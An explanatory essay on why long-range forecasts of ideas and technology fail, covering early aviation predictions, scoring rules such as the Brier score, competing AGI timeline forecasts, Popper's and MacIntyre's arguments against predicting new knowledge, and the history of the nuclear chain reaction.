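# Why long-range forecasts of ideas and technology fail, and what that means for forecasting AI

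## What is a long-range forecast, and when has one failed?

A long-range forecast is a prediction of what will happen a decade or more from now. Demographers make such forecasts about populations, energy planners make them about power stations, and AI researchers have made them about thinking machines since the mid-twentieth century. Sceptics argue that nobody can reliably make them about new ideas and technologies. Their argument matters in practice now because companies and governments are planning around expected dates for AI far more capable than today's.

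A long-range forecast is a statement about events ten or more years ahead that could turn out wrong. The ten-year threshold is a convention. Muehlhauser (2019) used it in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* when looking for the track record of old forecasts, and the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry notes that no agreed definition exists. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, so a forecast from 1964 about the year 2000 has a horizon of 36 years.

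### Four questions about a technology

A technology forecaster may be answering any of four questions: whether the technology is possible, what form it will take, when it will arrive, and what effect it will have. Forecasters often answer several at once, and they can be right on one and badly wrong on another. The aeroplane is a good example because many able people wrote about it shortly before and after it first flew.

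In *Anticipations*, his 1901 book of forecasts, the novelist H. G. Wells expected a successful aeroplane long before 2000 and very probably before 1950. The Wright brothers flew two years later, so he was right, but his date was too loose for anyone to plan around. He correctly expected armies to use the aeroplane at once, but wrongly thought it improbable that flying would ever seriously change transport.

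The astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted that flight would ever come. On 22 October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine had failed at its launch from a barge, Newcomb asked whether flight might be one of the problems "with which men can never cope", as quoted by Today in Science History. He added that past experience did not make this conclusion necessary, but he was firmer that success "must await progress of a different kind from that of invention". In *Is the Airship Coming?*, he had likewise argued that flight depended on new scientific discoveries. The Wrights, who built bicycles, flew eight weeks after Newcomb's October remarks, and they succeeded by designing, testing and rebuilding.

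The engineer Octave Chanute knew far more about flying machines than either man. When he wrote in The Popular Science Monthly (1904), three months after the first flight, he already knew that such machines could fly. He expected aeroplanes to be used for sport but still ruled them out as commercial carriers, because a machine's weight grows with the cube of its dimensions while its wing area grows only with the square. The geometry is correct, but later engineers overcame the problem with better engines, lighter structures and higher speeds, none of which were available to Chanute.

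Hudson Maxim, an inventor of explosives, erred in the other direction. Sunday Magazine's *Hudson Maxim On "A Coming War Of Aeroplanes"* quotes him imagining guests flying to a banquet in 2010 from Chicago and from summer estates in Maine. People do now fly such distances for a dinner, but Maxim pictured private machines and landing grounds "stretching in all directions", and most passengers fly in airliners. He also promised that flying would "very soon" be as safe as motoring was in his day.

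### How to tell whether a forecast failed

Maxim promised "very soon" without giving a date, so nobody can name the year in which his promise became false. Forecasters can avoid this problem with resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, forecasters in 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. It was about 6.1 billion, so they were a few per cent too high, and good criteria would have settled beforehand whether that counts as a hit. In another, forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Vague wording is only one obstacle to scoring old forecasts.

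Careful forecasters also state probabilities, and it usually takes many events to show that a probability was wrong. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days that they give a 30% chance of rain. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which tosses will land heads. A forecaster therefore also has to beat a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

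The Brier score measures accuracy in a single number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

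If one person gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens, the first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. On that question, the second person looks like a much better forecaster. But if they give the same forecasts for a hundred such events and five happen, the 5% forecaster scores 0.9025 five times and 0.0025 the other 95 times, for an average of 0.0475, while the 50% forecaster still averages 0.25. If twenty of the hundred had happened, the 5% forecaster's average would have been 0.1825, worse than the 0.16 for someone who gave every event a 20% chance.

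A low score can still mislead without a baseline. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* cites a study in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead and got a seemingly impressive Brier score of 0.07. But if about 8 in every 100 of the events happened, anyone who gave each event an 8% chance would have scored about the same without knowing anything about any particular country.

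"No change" is a hard baseline to beat on rare events. Sempere explains why with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening in any year. One forecaster predicts 2% every year and another predicts zero. The second scores slightly better until the catastrophe happens, which typically takes decades. If it happens in year fifty, the yearly scores add up to 0.98 for the first forecaster and 1.00 for the second, where lower is better. The forecaster who was right about the risk is behind for 49 years and then finishes only slightly ahead. A long record of successful "no change" forecasts is therefore weak evidence against a large change in the future.

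### One surprise and a run of surprises

A single surprise therefore does not refute a probability. Events assigned a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, and if they never happened, the forecaster would also be badly calibrated. A run of surprises is stronger evidence of a bad forecast, especially when the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster gives median dates for ten milestones, so that each is as likely to come early as late. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them come early is 1 in 1,024. After such a run, it is far more reasonable to blame the method than bad luck.

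AI forecasts may not fail independently, as this reasoning assumes, because milestones in AI share causes, such as the supply of chips and money. If progress as a whole speeds up, ten forecasts can fail for that one reason, and counting them as ten separate misses exaggerates the evidence. Errors are stronger evidence when they persist across several years, or across groups that used different methods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) had nearly all expected slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they graded their own detailed scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65%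 of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Revisions can reveal a flaw in a forecasting method before the outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to predict an earlier date next year should move the date now. When a group keeps revising in the same direction, it has probably been slow to use what it already knew. A single revision, even a large one, may only reflect new information.

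### What AGI means, and why the date moves with it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight in use. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work, while another is met by AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive.

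Some forecasters don't define what they are predicting. The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the prediction can't be scored without a definition.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when a majority of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen by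 then, a median date of 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), with even odds some years later.

Two more forecasts complete the comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

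| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
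| Grace and colleagues, same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The dates in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Much of the gap looks like an effect of wording, which is a worse problem for the forecasts than a real difference in subject would be. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, since full automation of labour needs economic adoption as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases.

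Other forecasts do differ in subject. AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists forecast when it will show up in productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues note that "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could both come true. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI because software spreads quickly. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its release.

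A forecast made in November 2026 about 2027 is not long-range under the ten-year convention, so a poor record for long-range forecasts is only indirect evidence against it.

### Three strengths of scepticism

The boldest sceptical thesis is that predicting new ideas is impossible in principle. In its best-known defence, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Failed forecasts cannot establish this thesis, because people also fail at things that are possible. Establishing it requires a valid argument from premises we have reason to accept. A method that repeatedly described the content of discoveries before anybody made them would count heavily against the thesis, but one lucky description would not. Even if the thesis is true, it does not rule out forecasts about ideas people already have. Wells, for example, already had the idea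 of an aeroplane, and could still ask when one would fly and what armies would do with it.

A more modest sceptic grants that long-range forecasting is possible but says it has been unreliable in practice. Testing this claim would require a large set of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, clear resolution criteria, stated probabilities, and a baseline such as "no change" or a continued trend. The sceptic would be right if the forecasts did no better than the baseline, and wrong if they clearly and repeatedly beat it.

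Such evidence is scarce. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, wrote in 2015 that he knew of no evidence that anybody could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", in a passage Sempere quotes. He added that in his earlier research, experts' accuracy declined toward chance at five years. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from hearing that claim. He also learned that only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published. Little can be inferred about inventions from either result, because the questions were about elections, growth rates and defence budgets.

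The third thesis is that long-range forecasts are too unreliable to guide particular decisions. Whether this is true can depend on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%, so a forecaster who puts that probability at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both buy it. If the precaution costs $20 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and only the second forecaster should buy it. To support this thesis, a sceptic has to name the decision and show that the plausible error in the forecast is large enough to change it.

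Even then, accuracy may not be enough. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as a change in investment or a diplomatic agreement. Sempere makes a similar complaint about forecasting tournaments on AI, where a typical question is how many language-processing papers researchers will post by 2030. A forecaster could answer that question perfectly without helping anyone make a decision.

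## Can the growth of knowledge be predicted in principle?

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book attacking Marxism and similar theories, Karl Popper summarised his argument that nobody can predict future discoveries. Unlike most historians, he used "historicism" to mean the view that social science should predict the course of history, and can do so by finding its laws or trends. In his review *Historical Laws* (1959), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained that he often could not tell who had ever held the view Popper was refuting. Popper may have described his opponents badly, but his argument applies to anybody who forecasts history.

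### Popper's argument

The preface contains five statements, which Vaden Masrani quotes in full in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021). In paraphrase, they are:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
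4. So there can be no theoretical science of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are pursuing a mistaken aim.

The first statement is hard to dispute. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen before their discovery. McDonough illustrates the step to the third statement with Thomas Malthus, the economist who warned around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births, and the starvation he predicted did not happen.

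But the first two statements don't fully support the third, because knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it equally. For example, everyone who will be over 30 in thirty years is already alive, so a demographer can estimate how many of them there will be without knowing what scientists will discover, unless the discoveries greatly change death rates.

Popper accepted this limit. Right after the five statements, he wrote that economists and others can still test their theories by predicting that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". He claimed to have ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may affect the events they predict.

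According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold, from unconditional prophecies, which state that something will happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they combine conditional predictions derived from physical laws with evidence that the conditions hold. Popper thought this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system nearly fits that description, but modern society does not.

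The argument depends mostly on the second statement. Popper found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true merely by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody knows any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is a truism, and it does not show that the exam contains any questions whose answers the students don't know.

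This objection succeeds against the one-sentence version of the argument. The article still considers it a good bet that unforeseen discoveries will shape the future, because they so often have. But that is an inference from history, and Popper said he had shown his conclusion "for strictly logical reasons". To support that claim, he needed to prove that some future knowledge cannot be predicted.

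### Why a predictor cannot get ahead of itself

Popper published such a proof in *The Open Universe* (1982). He credited the technique to a personal communication in about 1950 from Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science. The conclusion is that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own results by scientific methods before it reaches them.

In a simplified version of the argument, a machine has been given the laws of nature and a description of its own present state, and it calculates without error. The machine is part of the physical world, so its calculations take time. At noon, somebody asks it what result it will print at one o'clock, when it finishes a long piece of research. To work this out from the laws and its own state, the machine has to trace what it will do between noon and one, including the tracing itself. Tracing each step takes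 at least one more step, so the trace never gets ahead of the machine. The machine therefore can't finish predicting the result before one o'clock, when it prints it.

If the machine finds a shortcut and has the result by half past twelve, the result was never something it would learn only at one.

Popper then extended the argument from single predictors to societies. He treated scientists who share their results as one large predictor, which cannot work out its future results any sooner than it produces them. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

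The argument supports only the conclusion that every predictor will have some future results it cannot work out in advance. It may still predict others, but only some: a machine whose program ends by printing the word "finished" can correctly predict at noon what it will print at one. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) makes a similar point against a version of the argument that Popper published in 1950. That version relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined a computer trying to predict whether it would later be able to settle such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a better predictor that answers all mathematical questions with an error message, which it could easily predict.

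In 1950, Popper also argued that a predictor cannot describe its own act of describing and cannot hold enough information about itself. Rummens and Cuypers set both arguments aside because they consider a predictor with unlimited memory and speed. Human memory and speed are limited, so the arguments still apply to human forecasters. Reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith likewise called it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future.

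In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács gives a stronger argument for the limit on self-prediction. Following the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, Takács derives it from Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this correctly for every program. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This is a real proof and not a matter of definition, but it shows only that no single method works for every program. It is still easy to see that many particular programs will stop.

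### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not apply to an outside predictor. A faster machine with a copy of the first machine's program and data could run the same calculation and finish by half past twelve. Rummens and Cuypers accept that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it.

Even an outside observer cannot always predict what a system will do. In *Turing's Wager?*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2023) examine another of Turing's claims from 1950, that he had written a short program whose future behaviour nobody could work out by watching it, even in a thousand years. This difficulty arises because the observer sees only the behaviour and not the program, and it has nothing to do with self-prediction.

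Popper's limit is strongest for discoveries that are new to humanity, because nobody already knows the answer. A teacher can predict what her pupils will find in a physics experiment because physicists found it long ago. But anyone who worked out the content of the next great theory in physics would, in doing so, have discovered it.

The proof also doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. A machine that cannot finish the calculation by noon could still assign a 70% chance to one result and 30% to another, and it could be well calibrated over many such questions. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* reports that Deutsch, a physicist, considers any use of probability invalid here, and that he lists clever people whose predictions failed because they lacked ideas that came only later. The post asks how, if the future is unknowable, Deutsch can know that one way of predicting is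 biased in a particular direction. The self-prediction proof concerns exact results, so it cannot settle whether anyone can put sensible odds on unconceived alternatives, which are ideas that nobody has had yet.

Giving probabilities does not help a forecaster when a device is built to make the forecast wrong. Takács describes a superintelligent machine that has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon by pressing a button of that colour at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button the machine pressed and lights the other bulb. Rummens and Cuypers write the same problem in symbols. A correct prediction P has to match the action A, so P = A, but the circuit ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution, however much the predictor knows.

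Suppose the machine can instead announce a probability p that the blue bulb will light, and the circuit lights the red bulb whenever p is 0.5 or more and the blue bulb otherwise. The machine's Brier score is p² if p is at least 0.5, and (1 − p)² if p is lower. Its best possible score is 0.25, which it gets by announcing 50%, while an onlooker who keeps quiet can predict the bulb perfectly.

Something similar can happen when people read a forecast and act to prevent what it predicts. McDonough argues that this happened to Marx, who published an account of the flaws he expected to destroy capitalism. Capitalists could read it and change their practices. But research does not usually work like the circuit. A chemist who hears that somebody will probably invent a cheaper battery within ten years has no reason to avoid inventing one.

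The proof also does not apply to predicting that someone will solve a problem without predicting how. In 1980, a mathematician could have given odds that somebody would prove Fermat's Last Theorem by 2000. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995 that depended on a link between the theorem and a conjecture about elliptic curves. Gerhard Frey proposed that link only in the mid-1980s, but the mathematician could have been right about the date without knowing about it.

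### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reached a conclusion like Popper's without a formal proof. In a passage of *After Virtue* (1981) that Masrani quotes, someone in the Old Stone Age tells another person that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

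MacIntyre generalised this to any invention or discovery that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept. Predicting one requires explaining the new concept, and anyone who can explain it has already invented it. He concluded that the idea of predicting "radical conceptual innovation" is incoherent.

People have described many inventions long before anyone could build them. Mises Wire mentions that some people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set, but the engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton understood a good deal. In 1908, he proposed using cathode-ray tubes both to capture and to display the picture, and the BBC began a regular service with such tubes in 1936. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, about a century before engineers built general-purpose computers. In 1945, the writer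 Arthur C. Clarke described crewed space stations that would relay radio signals while staying above one point on the equator. He thought they were perhaps half a century away, but the first satellite reached that orbit 19 years later, without a crew.

MacIntyre could correctly reply that none of these cases refutes him. Babbage, for example, had already invented the concept of such a computer, so anyone who forecast computers in 1840 was forecasting that somebody would build one. But this reply makes the argument much less useful to a sceptic about technology forecasts. The working devices came 19 years, 28 years and about a century after they were described, which left enough time for long-range forecasts like the one Wells made about the aeroplane.

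A forecaster can also describe what an invention will do without describing the invention. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. His companion could have checked that prediction, and he could have made it without inventing the wheel. Forecasts of AGI usually take this form. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, specifies which jobs a system has to do, how well and at what cost, but not how the system works.

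MacIntyre's argument is strongest when even the purpose of an invention is new. Someone who has no concept of electricity cannot ask for a better way to generate it. A forecaster who lists future devices by purpose will leave out those that serve purposes nobody has thought of yet, and the missing devices may make the forecasts for the listed ones wrong.

### Laws and trends

Forecasters who cannot say what people will discover often extend a past trend instead, and Popper objected to this too. A scientific law holds everywhere and at all times, while a statement about a trend reports what has happened in a particular place over a particular period. A trend may stop or reverse if the conditions behind it change, so it cannot by itself support an unconditional prophecy. Popper called confusing trends with laws the central mistake of historicism, and remarked that historicists cannot imagine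 conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not deny that trends exist or that observing them can be useful. The same entry reports a criticism by Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had failed to show either that there are no laws of social development or that nobody could know them.

Masrani used the distinction to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a top moral priority. He opened by stating that Popper had proved it impossible to predict the future of humanity, but he omitted Popper's qualification. In response to an earlier post in the series, Max Daniel, then a scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had argued that forecasts about climate change and about AI safety differ in degree, not in kind.

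Daniel pointed out that the harm from climate change in 2100 will depend on batteries, solar cells, carbon capture and other technologies whose progress Popper would call unpredictable, yet hardly anyone concludes that governments should do nothing about climate change. He argued that climate forecasters extend trends and that AI forecasters can do the same. For example, they can estimate when, if Moore's law continued, a given sum would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Moore's "law", that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a trend in Popper's sense. Computing power equal to a brain's is hard to define, but climate forecasters face the same difficulty in defining an uninhabitable Earth.

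Masrani replied that forecasts in astronomy and climate science differ in kind from forecasts of AI. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because they rely on the law of gravitation and weak assumptions, such as that no asteroid will hit the comet first. Climate scientists rely on the greenhouse effect and the physics of how much water vapour warm air can hold. He argued that AI forecasters have only trends. He compared them to a parent whose child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, and who therefore expects the child to be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

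Masrani's main target was a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which sets out six scenarios for the number of future lives. In one, ten billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years, which makes 10¹⁴ lives. In another, digital minds spread across the Milky Way for ten trillion years, which makes 10⁴⁵. Masrani objected that all six scenarios hold a rate constant for absurdly long periods. It is harmless to calculate what would follow from stated assumptions. The scenarios become forecasts only when somebody assigns them probabilities and uses the results to choose what to do, and the arithmetic provides no support for those probabilities.

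Masrani is right that physicists can derive roughly how carbon dioxide warms the planet from principles that will still hold in 2100, while AI forecasters have no comparable principle for deriving what a given amount of computing power will achieve. But his distinction does not cleanly separate climate forecasts from AI forecasts, because anyone who forecasts the temperature in 2100 also has to make assumptions about what people will burn, which depends on politics, growth and inventions. He also weakens his case by quoting, in his appendix, a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought that their models did a good job of showing sea levels fifty years ahead.

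Daniel's example about computing power also avoids treating a trend as a law, because he said only what would follow if the trend continued. Its weak point is the step from cheap computing power to a machine that thinks. Researchers may need new ideas for that step, and we can't tell from a trend in chip prices what those ideas are or whether people will have them in time.

In a 2021 talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, *Popper vs macrohistory*, Anders Sandberg, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that Popper's critique overshoots its goal. He also discussed in what sense people can study long-range futures in a falsifiable way. Popper himself considered a theory scientific only if it was falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would conflict with it. A forecast with clear resolution criteria meets that standard, even if it is likely to be wrong. Masrani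 lists "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" among completely nonsensical predictions. Given an agreed definition of AGI, however, people in 2071 will be able to check whether it came true. Masrani may have good reasons to doubt the prediction, but neither Popper nor MacIntyre offers a reason to call it nonsense.

### From the content of ideas to dates, rates and consequences

The surviving part of Popper's argument limits predictions of content, because nobody can state a new idea in full before somebody has had it. This limit alone does not rule out forecasting when an invention will arrive, how fast a quantity will change or how an invention will affect society. To extend the limit to any of these forecasts, a sceptic has to show that the forecast depends on the content of ideas nobody has had yet.

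When a technology will arrive sometimes depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. If engineers know how a device should work and lack only money or better materials, they can estimate how long the remaining work will take. If the device needs a new idea, they cannot even list the remaining steps. Their best evidence may then be how long people took to solve similar problems, and they have to guess which problems are similar. They can still make a forecast, but their range of plausible dates should be much wider. Forecasters may also be wrong about whether a new idea is needed, as Newcomb was when he thought that flight needed new scientific discoveries.

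Rates of progress can depend less on which ideas people have, because many different ideas may push the same quantity in the same direction. Malthus would have avoided his error if he had allowed for farmers continuing to raise their yields in ways he could not name. Forecasters can trust such trends to varying degrees. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. If it doubles every three years from the start, it grows only about a hundredfold in that time and takes another ten years to reach a thousandfold. Forecasters can estimate how often technology trends slow by that much by studying past trends, but not from the logical difference between a trend and a law.

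The consequences of an invention are harder to forecast than rates, because they depend on what people invent afterwards. Chanute ruled out commercial aeroplanes because he did not foresee later inventions. The longer a chain of consequences, the more likely it is that some step depends on a later invention. A forecaster may do better with consequences that would follow from many possible designs. For example, a cheap machine that does a job as well as people do will probably lower wages in that job, however it works.

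McDonough gives a different basis for Popper's second statement, one that would apply directly to forecasts of dates and rates. On this reading, Popper denied that history follows fixed laws and thought the world resembles clouds more than clocks. Economists might predict the effects of a stimulus over the next few years with some confidence, but not over ten years, and certainly not over fifty or a hundred. If this is the real basis of the argument, the argument covers far more than new ideas, but logic alone can no longer establish it. People can find out how unpredictable a given part of the world is, and how quickly forecasts of it lose accuracy, only by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

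## How can anyone assign odds to ideas nobody has had?

Popper and MacIntyre argued that nobody can describe a new idea before someone has it, but a forecaster might still give odds that someone will have an idea that works. Forecasters usually do this by listing the routes to an invention, estimating the chance of each and combining the estimates. The list leaves out any route that nobody has thought of, and sceptics argue that these are often the routes that matter.

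### Theories missing from the list

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made the best-known historical case for this worry in his book on scientific theories, *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often argue by elimination, ruling out all but one of several rival explanations and accepting the one that remains. Stanford objects that this is reliable only if scientists can be reasonably sure they have considered every plausible rival, and he thinks that in fundamental science they usually cannot (Ruhmkorff 2011, *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*).

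Stanford's main evidence comes from three nineteenth-century biologists who studied heredity. Charles Darwin thought that a parent's features directly cause the matching features in its offspring, and did not consider that both might have a common cause, which biologists now call genes. Francis Galton did not consider that one unit of hereditary material might have no effect without others. August Weismann could not think of a way for specialised cells to keep a complete copy of an organism's hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all three ideas they had missed. Stanford chose biology because he expected such failures to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics.

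The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also didn't match the theory, they tried the same explanation and named the supposed planet Vulcan, but it does not exist. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, a theory that no astronomer of the 1850s could have listed as a possible explanation.

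The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that Stanford had shown the limits of individual scientists, not of science as a whole. His three biologists worked within about 25 years of one another in a small field, and other scientists soon supplied what they had missed. Konstantinou (2022), in the seminar paper *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, adds that today's scientists share results faster, specialise more and review one another's work. This is a good defence of science, but it reassures forecasters less, because a field that takes thirty years to find the right theory has still succeeded, even though anyone who listed the possibilities at the start would have left that theory out.

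Ruhmkorff himself objects to how Stanford chose his cases. All of them are theories that scientists later abandoned, and scientists usually abandon a theory for one that nobody had thought of before. Stanford had no way to include cases in which scientists had not missed an alternative. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to record places that have none.

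Histories of technology have the same bias, because an invention that surprised the experts makes a better story than one that arrived by a route they expected, such as television by cathode-ray tube. Stanford's cases show that able people can fail to consider the idea that eventually succeeds, but not how often this happens.

### Stepping stones that look like something else

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious invention rarely resemble it. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephone equipment, and decades later others used them to build the first electronic computers. Someone trying to build a better calculating machine in 1905 would probably have worked on gears rather than vacuum tubes.

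Part of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the variants they liked best. Stanley was not trying to make a car when he bred a picture of one from another user's alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. He and a colleague later had a program try to breed pictures that visitors had already found, rewarding it for getting closer to the target, and it usually failed.

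Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When they ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs solved it.

They had designed that maze so that heading for the exit led into dead ends. The experiment shows how badly a search can go when resemblance misleads, but resemblance doesn't always mislead inventors. The Wright brothers' gliders looked much like their aeroplane. Still, resemblance is a poor measure of how close an invention is, and forecasters who rely on it can be much too early or much too late. A machine that looks close to the goal may be a dead end, and the missing part may already exist in a field they have never looked at.

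### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic power

At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed experiments on changing one element into another. He called the process a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said anyone who looked to it for power was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's Times, as quoted in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), also called such hopes "the merest moonshine".

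Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, in which physicists fired protons at nuclei and on average put in far more energy than they got out. But the Nature report that dismissed atomic power also predicted that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, would prove a very powerful tool for research. Neutrons turned out to be the most important ingredient of atomic power, because they have no electric charge and so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons.

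Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. While crossing a street, he realized that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction in a large enough lump of it would set off more, creating a self-sustaining chain. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day the Times printed its report. Szilard later remembered only that it came around the time of the meeting, so the popular story that he answered Rutherford within a day may be inaccurate.

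Szilard also didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, which cannot. In 1934 he applied for a patent that relied partly on particles nobody had detected, and a physicist who read it then could reasonably have dismissed it. He needed nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium, but Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the evidence for it until December 1938.

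Even after that discovery, Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on neutrons, called a chain reaction a remote possibility. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi answered "10 percent". On 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first working chain reaction.

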